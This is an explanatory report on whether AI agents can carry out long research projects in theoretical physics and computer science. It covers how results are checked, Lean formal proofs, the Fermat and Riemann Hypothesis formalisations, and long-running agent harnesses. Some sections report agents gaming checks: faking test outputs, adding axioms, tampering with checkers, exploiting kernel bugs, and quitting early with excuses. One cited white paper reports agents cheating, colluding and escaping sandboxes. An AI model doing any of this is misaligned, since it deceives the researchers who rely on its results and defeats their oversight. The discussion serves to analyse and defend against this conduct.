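# Can AI agents carry out multi-year research on their own where results are cheap to check?

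## What the question is and the terms it needs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to hand parts of their work to AI agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that works in a loop. It reads the state of a task, uses a tool such as a terminal or a literature search, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or someone stops it. Based on OpenAI's own measurements, *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks by September 2026 that would take a skilled person a few days. It is still unclear whether agents can carry out projects that take years. Theoretical physics and computer science are good fields in which to study this question, because people there work almost entirely on paper and computers, and a result often takes far less work to check than to produce. A field where results are this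 much easier to check than to produce is a verifiable domain.

### What a project of several years contains

In an invented example, a physicist and her doctoral student want to predict more precisely how fast a certain heavy particle decays. The known formula is the leading part of a series, and they set out to calculate the next term. Following a standard method, they list every process that contributes, turn each into an integral, reduce the thousands of integrals to a few dozen on which the rest depend, and evaluate those. Each stage produces something the next one uses, such as a list, a table or a program, so a wrong sign in the list will carry through every later stage unnoticed.

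Eight months in, the two physicists find that their method doesn't work for one family of integrals. They could settle for an approximation, but they instead spend the winter learning a numerical technique that neither has used before. They eventually get a number, which other physicists still have to accept. Those physicists may accept it because it agrees with older calculations in the special cases those cover, or because a second group independently gets the same number.

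The project contains a question someone thought worth asking, a method, a long chain of intermediate results, at least one change of direction, and an outside evaluation. An agent that could do every calculation in the project might still fail at the choice the physicists faced after eight months.

### Three meanings of length

Suppose the project took the two physicists three years. That is calendar time, which runs from posing the question to having a paper accepted and includes their teaching, their other projects and five months of waiting for referees. They might have spent 1,600 hours on the calculation, or 200 eight-hour working days, which is their human labour time. Now suppose that ten agents work on the same calculation in parallel for 40 hours. Their running time is 40 hours by the clock, or 400 agent-hours in total. The physicists then need three months to convince themselves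 that the answer is right.

Someone could truthfully write in a press release that agents had done a three-year project in under two days, even though they had done less than one working year of labour and nobody could rely on the answer for three months.

Human labour time is the most useful of these measures for judging how hard a task is, because it doesn't depend on how many agents work on the task or how fast their chips are. Time horizons, the usual measure of how long a task a model can complete, are expressed in human labour time. It is still an estimate, because it depends on which skilled person one has in mind, and nobody has been timed on work that hasn't been done before.

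OpenAI's own figures use more than one of these units. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spent a night retrying a failed job would add as much to it as one that spent the night solving a problem. It shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. In November the company reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The first figure is per workday of labour and the second per calendar day, so the ratio between them is not a growth rate. The company's success rates refer to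 human labour time. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents complete 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A case from microbiology shows how easily these units get mixed in a comparison. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out how certain bacteria pass on resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched his team's own, as Google DeepMind recounts in *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The decade is calendar time, while the two days are running time. The two periods also cover different work, because the team spent much of the decade trying to prove the hypothesis and Co-Scientist only proposed it.

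### Models, harnesses and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. An average English word is slightly more than one token. Companies charge for their models by the token, so spending on tokens is a rough measure of how much people use agents. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October 2026, at the list prices outside customers pay.

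The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. The instructions, the files the model has opened, the output of every program it has run and its own earlier reasoning all count toward this limit. A window of a million tokens would hold about 750,000 words, which is ample for a single question, but the logs of a project that runs for months will overflow it. The model loses whatever no longer fits unless a summary or a file preserves it outside the window.

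Keeping such files is one job of the harness, the software around the model. Google DeepMind, which also calls it "scaffolding", describes it as code that gives the model structure, memory and tools, such as scientific software and literature search, and lets an agent call on other agents. The model and its harness together make up the agent. Early harnesses gave detailed instructions for planning and using tools, but these instructions often failed to transfer to later generations of models.

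Two ways of training a model matter most here. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce the next step that an expert, either a person or another model, took. It trains on trajectories, which are ordered records of the steps in a piece of work and what came back after each. If h_t is everything recorded before step t, and a_t is the step the expert then took, training adjusts the model to maximize the sum of log p(a_t | h_t) over all the recorded steps, where p is the probability the model gives to the expert's step. A full record of the decay calculation would include the integrals that failed and the switch to a numerical technique, so a model could learn to make that switch in a similar situation, but it would also learn the physicists' bad habits.

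In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem and an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes the steps in accepted attempts more likely and the steps in rejected attempts less likely. The method needs no record of how people worked. If an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one 0, training pushes up the average reward, which is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. If the checker lets some wrong answers through, training can make those more likely too. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by particle theorists, credits this method with rapid advances in agents. It also links the method to well-publicised incidents in which agents cheated, colluded with one another or broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them, and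 suggests insufficient human oversight as one explanation.

This second method requires many attempts, each with a verdict, which makes it hard to use for long projects. A 1,600-hour calculation that ends in a single "accept" or "reject" provides very little information for training, because the verdict does not show which of several thousand steps led to it. Recorded work by experts contains information about every step, which is the main argument for collecting it. Experiments are needed to find out whether models trained on such records become better researchers.

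### Why theoretical physics and computer science

In much of science, laboratory work limits how fast research can go. In an example from Google DeepMind, an agent can propose a gene that might reverse the ageing of cells, but somebody then has to grow the cells, and more computing power doesn't make them grow faster. In mathematics and computer science, ideas can be both proposed and tested on a computer. For example, an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can then check every step. Fleming and colleagues make a similar case for formal theory, the part of physics nearest to mathematics, which they call a natural testing ground for autonomous agents. Its data arise from definitions, so physicists can generate and validate them without an experiment.

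Only part of physics has results that are easy to check. Many derivations run to dozens of pages that no program can check, and a theory with no errors in it may still not match nature. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on page 10 of an agent's output can invalidate the whole output. Finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise. Results within these fields vary greatly in how easy they are to check, and this variation explains much of the disagreement about what agents have achieved there.

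Theory projects are also small enough that one can at least imagine an agent doing all the work. Fleming and colleagues estimate that a well-funded theory group at a university has perhaps one professor, one postdoctoral researcher and several graduate students, while an experimental collaboration has on the order of a thousand members.

Work on a computer can also be recorded with little extra effort, including successive versions of a program, the commands someone typed and the drafts of a paper. Fleming and colleagues want theorists to pool one kind of record across many groups: the prompts they give to agents, the code and tool calls that follow, the failures, and the corrections that physicists make. Such a collection would mostly show agents at work. Recorded workflows in which experts solve the problem themselves are harder to obtain, and even a complete one would miss what two people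 settle at a blackboard. Doing the work on a computer also does not by itself make the skill visible. Google DeepMind counts the knack of getting a simulation to run well as tacit knowledge, craft that scientists find hard to put into words.

### Who directs the work, and OpenAI's goal for 2028

An agent can run for a week with little autonomy, because autonomy depends on how much the agent decides. At the lowest level, a person directs each step. With more autonomy, a person sets the problem and reviews the result, and the agent decides how to do the work. At the highest level, the agent also chooses the problem.

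Fleming and colleagues similarly distinguish a supervised research assistant, an autonomous scientific assistant and an autonomous scientist, though their middle category is narrower. It covers complex but predictable work that uses established methods and needs little new insight. They think current or near-term AI can automate many such tasks. They say only that physicists should investigate whether the autonomous scientist is viable, and that this will take a lot of experimenting.

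Companies have not yet claimed to have an agent that chooses its own problem. OpenAI calls its present system an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI says that over the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Infobae, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

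High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August 2026. When the company asked its staff where the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model, came from, the researchers on the first stage of training credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of the same group said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Infobae reports. One of them credited Codex with key insights. In future, it may therefore be harder than the degrees of autonomy suggest to tell whether an agent is carrying out a person's idea or contributing its own.

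The question has some urgency because OpenAI has set a target date for an autonomous AI researcher. In the autumn of 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run independent projects, by March 2028, as The Decoder reported at the time. OpenAI has since kept the 2028 date but described the goal in different ways. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote more cautiously, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), that by March 2028 "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research may come from AI systems working in tandem with its own researchers. In September OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and described the aim as a system that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026), covering the same announcement, described a system that could set its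 own research questions. The November report described people as "still central" to AI development, and Infobae's long account of it mentions no new date.

These descriptions have different requirements. Agents that wrote most of the company's code and ran most of its experiments, on questions that people had chosen, would probably meet the June 2026 description but would fail the 2025 one. The goal also concerns research on AI itself, where OpenAI owns the computers, the code and the records of its staff at work. Success there would be weaker evidence about theoretical physics, where no single organisation has all of these.

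### The parts of the question

Suppose that an agent takes on the decay calculation alone. Somebody must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one with much less work than redoing the calculation. Otherwise, the agent has only moved the labour from calculating to checking. The agent also needs continuity, which means that in its tenth week it can still build on what it established in its first, even though nothing from that week is left in the context window. A small chance of an unnoticed mistake in each step becomes a large chance over thousands of steps unless something catches the mistakes, so a good record on tasks that take an afternoon does not by itself show that an agent can do research that takes a year.

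Then the integrals fail, and the agent has to judge whether to persist, approximate or try another technique, and later whether it has finished. Some of the OpenAI researchers Infobae cites say agents still lack this "research taste". Neither a better checker nor a longer memory would supply it. If it has to come from training, someone must first find examples of it. Published papers are a poor source, because the physicists' paper, for example, would report the numerical technique that worked and leave out most of the eight months of work before it.

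## How results are checked and what checking costs

The two physicists can check their number for the decay rate in several ways, some taking a few seconds and others taking months of other people's time. A checker is any procedure, run by a machine or by people, that accepts or rejects a result. How far anyone can rely on an agent working alone depends on how much time and work its checker takes and on the checker's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong results it accepts.

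### Putting a candidate into a formula

Checking takes the least work when the result is an object that has to meet fixed conditions. For example, anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it and seeing whether the two sides are equal. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers at the company had an agent built on Claude write a program to pack 27 circles into a square. The circles may differ in size but may not overlap or cross the square's edge, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

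The answer is a list of 27 centres and 27 radii. Take a square with sides of length 1, and let circle i have its centre at (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i. A checking program has to confirm that every circle lies inside the square:

r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i and r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i

It also has to confirm that no two circles i and j overlap:

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)²

The first condition gives four inequalities per circle, or 108 in all, and the second gives one for each of the 351 pairs. The program then adds up the radii, which total 2.685978684198 for the agent's arrangement. That is about 0.023% more than D. W. Cantrell's 2.685350025228, which had been the record since 2011. Cognizant's checker shares no code with the agent's program and finishes in a fraction of a second. Packomania, the site that keeps such records, has accepted the arrangement.

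The main risk here is rounding error. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a poorly written checker might accept two circles that overlap by a billionth of a unit. The agent's program rules out such overlaps with a final rescaling step, and the gain over the old record, about 0.0006, is far larger than a rounding error anyway.

The check does not establish whether a better arrangement exists, and proving that none does would be much harder. It also does not measure how good the agent's program is, so the team ran every version fifty times from different starting layouts. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, could already reach the record. Roughly another $12 of work raised the success rate from 10% to 14% per attempt. This low success rate hardly matters when results are so easy to check, because twenty attempts at 14% would give a 95% chance of reaching the record.

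### Tests, second methods and known limits

A single substitution can't check a program that has to work on many inputs. Programmers instead test the program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they know and comparing the results. A passed test shows only that the program is right for that input. The physicists' program for reducing integrals might pass tests on fifty textbook integrals and still fail on the family that their first method couldn't handle, for which nobody has a correct answer to compare against.

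Recomputing a result by a second method takes about as much work as getting it the first time, but it works when no answer is known in advance. If one group reduces the integrals with algebra, another evaluates them numerically, and the two agree to ten digits, a slip in either calculation is very unlikely, because two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever produce the same wrong number. The comparison misses any error that the groups share. If both started from the same incomplete list of processes, they would agree on a wrong answer. Two agents that run on the same model may share more errors than two groups of people would, because they learned from the same data.

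Physicists have a quicker test as well, which is to see whether a new formula gives the known result in a special case. Einstein's formula for the kinetic energy of a mass m moving at speed v, for instance, expands to

½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + ...

where c is the speed of light. At low speeds only the first term matters, and it matches the older formula of Newtonian mechanics. A student who wrote ⅝ instead of ⅜ in the second term would have a wrong formula that passes this test perfectly. Symmetries work in a similar way. If swapping two identical particles changes the calculated rate, the calculation is certainly wrong, but many wrong calculations also stay the same under the swap. These tests take minutes and are excellent at rejecting results. They are much weaker as grounds for accepting one, unless a result passes many of them that a wrong formula would be unlikely to satisfy together.

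### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof covers every case at once. The best-known language for such proofs is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. In Lean, a statement is a type, which is roughly a specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A long proof is a very large expression made up of such pieces. A program can check it without any mathematical judgement by working out the type of each piece from the types of its parts, then comparing the type of the whole with the statement to be proved.

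Lean divides the work between two programs, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program called the elaborator translates what a person or an agent writes, including shortcuts, into a minimal language, and a small one called the kernel checks the translation step by step. A mistake in the elaborator can produce a faulty proof, but the kernel should reject it, so people mainly have to trust the kernel. Kernels have had bugs too. Programmers have therefore written several in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

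The kernel leaves some things for people to check. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the Italian company noze about a batch of machine-written proofs, lists them. Someone writing a proof can add an axiom, which assumes something without proving it, or write "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean will still accept everything built on it. Lean can list what a theorem depends on, so both are easy to find.

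Checking that the formal statement means what its author intended is harder. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone formalises it but mistakenly requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true. An agent can prove it in one line, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Only someone who reads the statement and the definitions it uses will notice the mistake.

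### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Most of the work of a formal proof is in writing it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof. Its author suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, especially in the study of how much computation problems require, and that this is why so few of the field's theorems have been formalized in Lean.

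Mathematicians have usually divided up the work. They write a "blueprint" that lists every statement a proof needs and shows how the statements depend on one another, and volunteers each take a piece. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one such project, on the distribution of prime numbers, in which software engineers with a few spare hours at weekends worked through the goals one at a time.

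Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura told Superinteressante that in April 2026 Buzzard laughed when someone asked whether AI would help. On 4 September Anthropic announced that its agents had finished the formalization in 11 days. According to company details reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final version uses 29,500. The company also said that people gave occasional high-level guidance and wrote none of the code.

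The 11 days are running time for many agents at once, while the five years are calendar time for a project with volunteers, so the comparison overstates the difference in labour. Anthropic had also tried several times before, and work from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The agents also drew on people's work, using Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and adapting files from Buzzard's project, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). They followed the argument that Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

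Even with these qualifications, the agents completed a very large project that experts had expected to take years. The account of how they did it comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can check the result without trusting the company. Buzzard, whose own project it overtook, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The case is good evidence that agents can complete a long project when a checker can verify each step and the route is known, as it was here because Wiles had already found the ideas.

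The result also shows how long formal proofs can be. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, and the Lean version has about 100,000 lines for each of them. That ratio overstates how much formalisation lengthens a proof, because the agents also had to formalise many earlier results that Wiles relied on. Axiom Math, a start-up, has had agents formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work that builds up its subject from college-level algebra. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the project's 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 per page. If agents write the lines, proofs of this length take computing time instead of years of volunteer work.

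### Expert reading

Experts still make the final check of most results by reading them, which can be very slow. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka. In January 2003, Hales announced a project to prove the result formally, which he completed in August 2014. Formal proof took longer than refereeing in that case, but it is now faster for proofs that agents can formalise in days.

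Experts do find subtle errors. Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained one, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor. Checking the published proof took months of work, according to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Experts can also dismiss a weak proof quickly. Michael Atiyah claimed in a 2018 lecture to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and by the next day other mathematicians had found inconsistencies in his five-page argument, according to Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*.

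Bad writing used to help referees spot bad proofs quickly. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao of UCLA says that bad mathematicians also tended to write badly and stress the wrong things. He says AI has made writing quality an unreliable sign, because AI proofs look convincing whether or not they are right. A referee may therefore have to read all of a machine-written proof to find out that it is worthless.

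Unlike a kernel check, reading a proof also gives mathematicians an idea of why the result is true and what else might follow from it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that working through a paper should leave a reader with a deep understanding. He had not yet reached that understanding of the proof he was discussing, although a computer had already accepted it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

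That proof is the largest test of these methods so far. The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all of them are wrong.

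Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. He writes in the note that he guided the project to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof, and he thought it inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable text. Many newspapers repeated his remark that a written version had run to 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he has since apologised for the remark, calling it a joke. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 24,000 hours, or 12 working years, just to read the Lean code.

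Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, answers all four for Alpöge's proof.

Buzzard first asks whether the statement is the right one. Alpöge took it from Mathlib rather than writing it himself, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the work behind it more than a year earlier in a refereed journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Checking such a statement takes experts because of details like the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The formal Riemann hypothesis therefore excludes the number 1 as well as the negative even integers, and states that any other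 zero has real part ½.

The next two checks are whether the code compiles and whether it proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. To check the statement, the communities wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. This guards against a hidden redefinition of a term in the proof.

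To test whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean, several people ran it through different checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. A second kernel, nanoda, also accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on, and the only axioms were Lean's three standard ones. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran nanoda too, which took about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, which took just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Rubinstein ran his check with Anthropic's own coding agent, which would be a weakness if his were the only check, but he published the scripts, and others got the same result independently.

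con-leche matters because it addresses a deeper doubt, that Lean's logic itself might be unsound. Its author wrote it after a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, which people had found with the help of AI. The program comes with a formal proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. For the hypothesis to be unproved now, the statement would have to be wrong in a way that specialists overlooked, or several separately written checkers would have to fail on the same proof. Both are very unlikely.

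On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day. The proof still isn't easy to read. His 265-page draft guide for mathematicians, from 22 November, leaves 13 of the steps it needs as unproved hypotheses. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page explanation of the central argument on 2 December. Neither the guide nor the explanation is a refereed paper.

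The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," International Business Times reports. The institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to its "active" ones, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. Under the rules, a solution must normally appear in a refereed journal and then gain broad acceptance among mathematicians over at least two years. The board can accept a less strict form of publication, but an award before the end of 2028 still looks impossible unless the institute changes its rules. The institute has awarded the prize for only one of its seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002 and the award followed in 2010, according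 to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

The proof of the hypothesis meets the strictest available standard of logic, but few people, if any, fully understand it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, said he was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The case doesn't show that an agent can run such a project alone, because a specialist chose the problem and steered the work for six weeks.

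### Passing a check without solving the problem

The precautions around Alpöge's proof, which may look excessive for an honest mathematician, make sense because an agent trying to pass a checker may find a way to do it that nobody intended. Tao told Live Science that AI systems "cheat like crazy" to reach whatever goal people set them.

Each kind of check has its own weaknesses. An agent that writes packing programs could exploit a checker's tolerance for rounding by letting the circles overlap slightly. An agent that has to pass tests could find the expected outputs and have its program print them instead of calculating them. An agent that writes Lean could add an axiom, change a definition, or include code that tampers with the checking software. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against tampering by checking an exported copy of Alpöge's proof that contains no code to run.

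An agent could also look for a bug in the kernel itself. Mereja mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It is unclear how worried to be about this. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. He still thought it urgent to have a checker that is itself proved correct. Small flaws matter more when agents can try repeatedly, because a checker that accepts one wrong result in a thousand will more likely than not accept at least one if an agent submits a thousand wrong ones.

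A result can also pass every check without solving the original problem, even when no one cheats. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Clay prize question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, their proof concerns a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians have been arguing over whether this answers the prize question. Lean confirmed the logic, according to Superinteressante, but that doesn't settle the argument. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the prize problem, and people can disagree about what the problem was meant to ask.

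### Checking as the bottleneck

If agents make results easier to produce and people still have to do much of the checking, unchecked results will pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this across the sciences. The team, largely from Google and Google DeepMind, combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's language model Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. To pick out research in the Gemini data, the team removed private and educational use with one classifier, kept only the occupations where research is concentrated, and then identified the scientific work within those with a second classifier.

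Nearly half of the scientists in the survey use AI every day. They say it saves them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. They use language models for general analysis, writing and code, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own fields. They also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying AI output, and a shift towards safer research questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from tasks such as computation to experiments and validation.

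The evidence is suggestive but limited. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, which tend to be unreliable for time spent on particular tasks. The growth of the backlog is also self-reported, because the study is a first snapshot and nobody has measured the backlog over several years. Google sells the model whose use it studied, although a finding that verification is holding scientists back does little to promote it. Some of the backlog consists of hypotheses waiting for a laboratory, which theoretical physicists and computer scientists mostly don't need, but they have to spend time verifying output as much as anyone does.

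Mehta reports that OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts in one month, claiming to solve some of the field's hardest problems. At a week each, one referee would need about 15 working years to read them all. If a manuscript includes a Lean proof, Lean's kernel can check the steps in minutes or hours, and the referee can spend the week judging whether the statement is the right one and whether the result matters.

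## How an agent keeps a project going for days or weeks

An agent can use a checker to find out that a result is wrong, but someone still has to decide what to try next. Most scientists who use agents decide each step themselves, in conversation with the agent. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes what it took to leave an agent alone with a large task for a few days. Mishra-Sharma is a researcher at Anthropic, and the agent ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.6.

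The task was to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang. The program follows photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe by solving coupled equations. Cosmologists compare its predictions with telescope data to work out, for example, how much dark matter there is. The two standard solvers are CLASS and CAMB. Mishra-Sharma wanted a differentiable version, which also calculates how the prediction changes with each input, so that a fitting program can move directly toward better values. Expert groups had built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, which typically took months to years of researcher time. Mishra-Sharma knew the field only in outline and could not have written one himself in any reasonable time.

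### The parts of a long run

Mishra-Sharma and Claude first wrote a plan and saved it in a file that the harness, Claude Code, keeps in the context window throughout. The plan required the new solver to have every feature of CLASS and to match CLASS's main results to within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS and CAMB agree with each other. An agent can measure its progress toward a goal this exact. The agent could also edit the plan as it learned more, which is useful but means an agent could relax a goal it finds hard to meet.

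The agent also used CLASS as the reference, writing tests that compared its own program with CLASS and running them as it worked. In a Boltzmann solver, a small error in the step where electrons and nuclei first combine into atoms changes the results of every later step, so a test of the final output would reveal an error but not where it began. By comparing the two programs stage by stage, the agent could find where their results first differed.

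No context window holds several days of work, so the agent kept a second file as a lab notebook. Mishra-Sharma thinks a good notebook lists the current status, the finished tasks, the accuracy at each checkpoint, and the approaches that failed and why. A typical entry would say that one method failed because the equations were too "stiff", meaning that some quantities change far faster than others, and that the agent had switched to a method made for stiff equations. Without that entry, an agent starting with an empty context window would probably try the failed method again.

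The agent also saved a version of the program after every meaningful piece of work, using Git, the standard tool for this. It had to run the tests before each save and could never save a version that broke a test the program had already passed. If a change went wrong, the agent or Mishra-Sharma could go back to the last good version. He followed the saved versions on his phone.

How many agents to use depends on the task. In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude built a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) over roughly 2,000 sessions, and many agents could work on it in parallel. The stages of a Boltzmann solver depend on one another too closely to be built that way. Mishra-Sharma thinks such a task suits a single agent that works through it in order and starts sub-agents for separate parts as needed.

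The last part is a rule for stopping. Agents sometimes make excuses to quit early, such as suggesting that everyone resume the work tomorrow. One remedy is the "Ralph loop", a small program that sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished, prompting it to check whether it really has. In Mishra-Sharma's example, the loop repeats until the agent writes "DONE", up to 20 times. This guards against laziness, but an agent that mistakenly believes it has finished can still end the run, because the loop doesn't check the work. A stricter version would end the run only when the tests show agreement to 0.1%.

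After a few days the new solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs. It had not reached 0.1% everywhere, and in some regimes the disagreement was still too large for real use. For a while the agent tested the program at only one set of input values, so it missed bugs that showed up at others. It also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. Mishra-Sharma concludes that agents can compress months or even years of work into days. His example supports a weaker claim, because the months and years are what experts took to finish their solvers, and going from 1% to 0.1% may take the agent longer than all the work before it. The task also included an almost perfect reference to check against, which new research does not have.

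Other groups use nearly the same parts. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for mathematics and machine learning in which the agent reads an instruction file at the start of every session and keeps a running report and a to-do list. The instructions include good research practices, such as changing only one variable per experiment. The team's longest session without human intervention lasted over 20 hours, though an agent can spend much of such a session waiting. A screenshot of another session, taken 8 hours and 39 minutes in, shows six training runs under way and a token count of only about 39,000. The team warns that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan is vague.

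### Three harnesses for physics

A theorist working on a new problem has no reference code like CLASS to compare results with, and usually no Lean proof either. Harnesses for theoretical physics therefore have agents check one another's work, and test each result against rules that any correct answer must obey.

Hugging Face, best known for hosting open AI models, made *physics-intern* (2026). *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysMaster, which comes largely from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Physical Superintelligence's *Get Physics Done* adds physics commands to general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The start-up launched publicly in September 2026 with $58 million, according to Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026).

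| Harness | What it stores | Who reviews the work | What the checks cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMaster | A full record of each attempt, short summaries that other attempts can use, and lessons for later tasks | A critic agent scores every complete solution | Soundness and fit to the task, with code to verify numbers |
| Get Physics Done | Files for the project, its requirements, the roadmap and the current state | A verification stage, a peer-review stage for the manuscript, and the physicist at checkpoints | Dimensions, limiting cases, symmetries, conservation laws, numerical stability |
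| physics-intern | Questions, hypotheses, established results, dead ends and a list of required checks | A reviewer for each hypothesis, a senior critic for the whole project, and an adjudicator for disputes | Dimensions, limiting cases, symmetries, conservation laws, and a second calculation of formulas |

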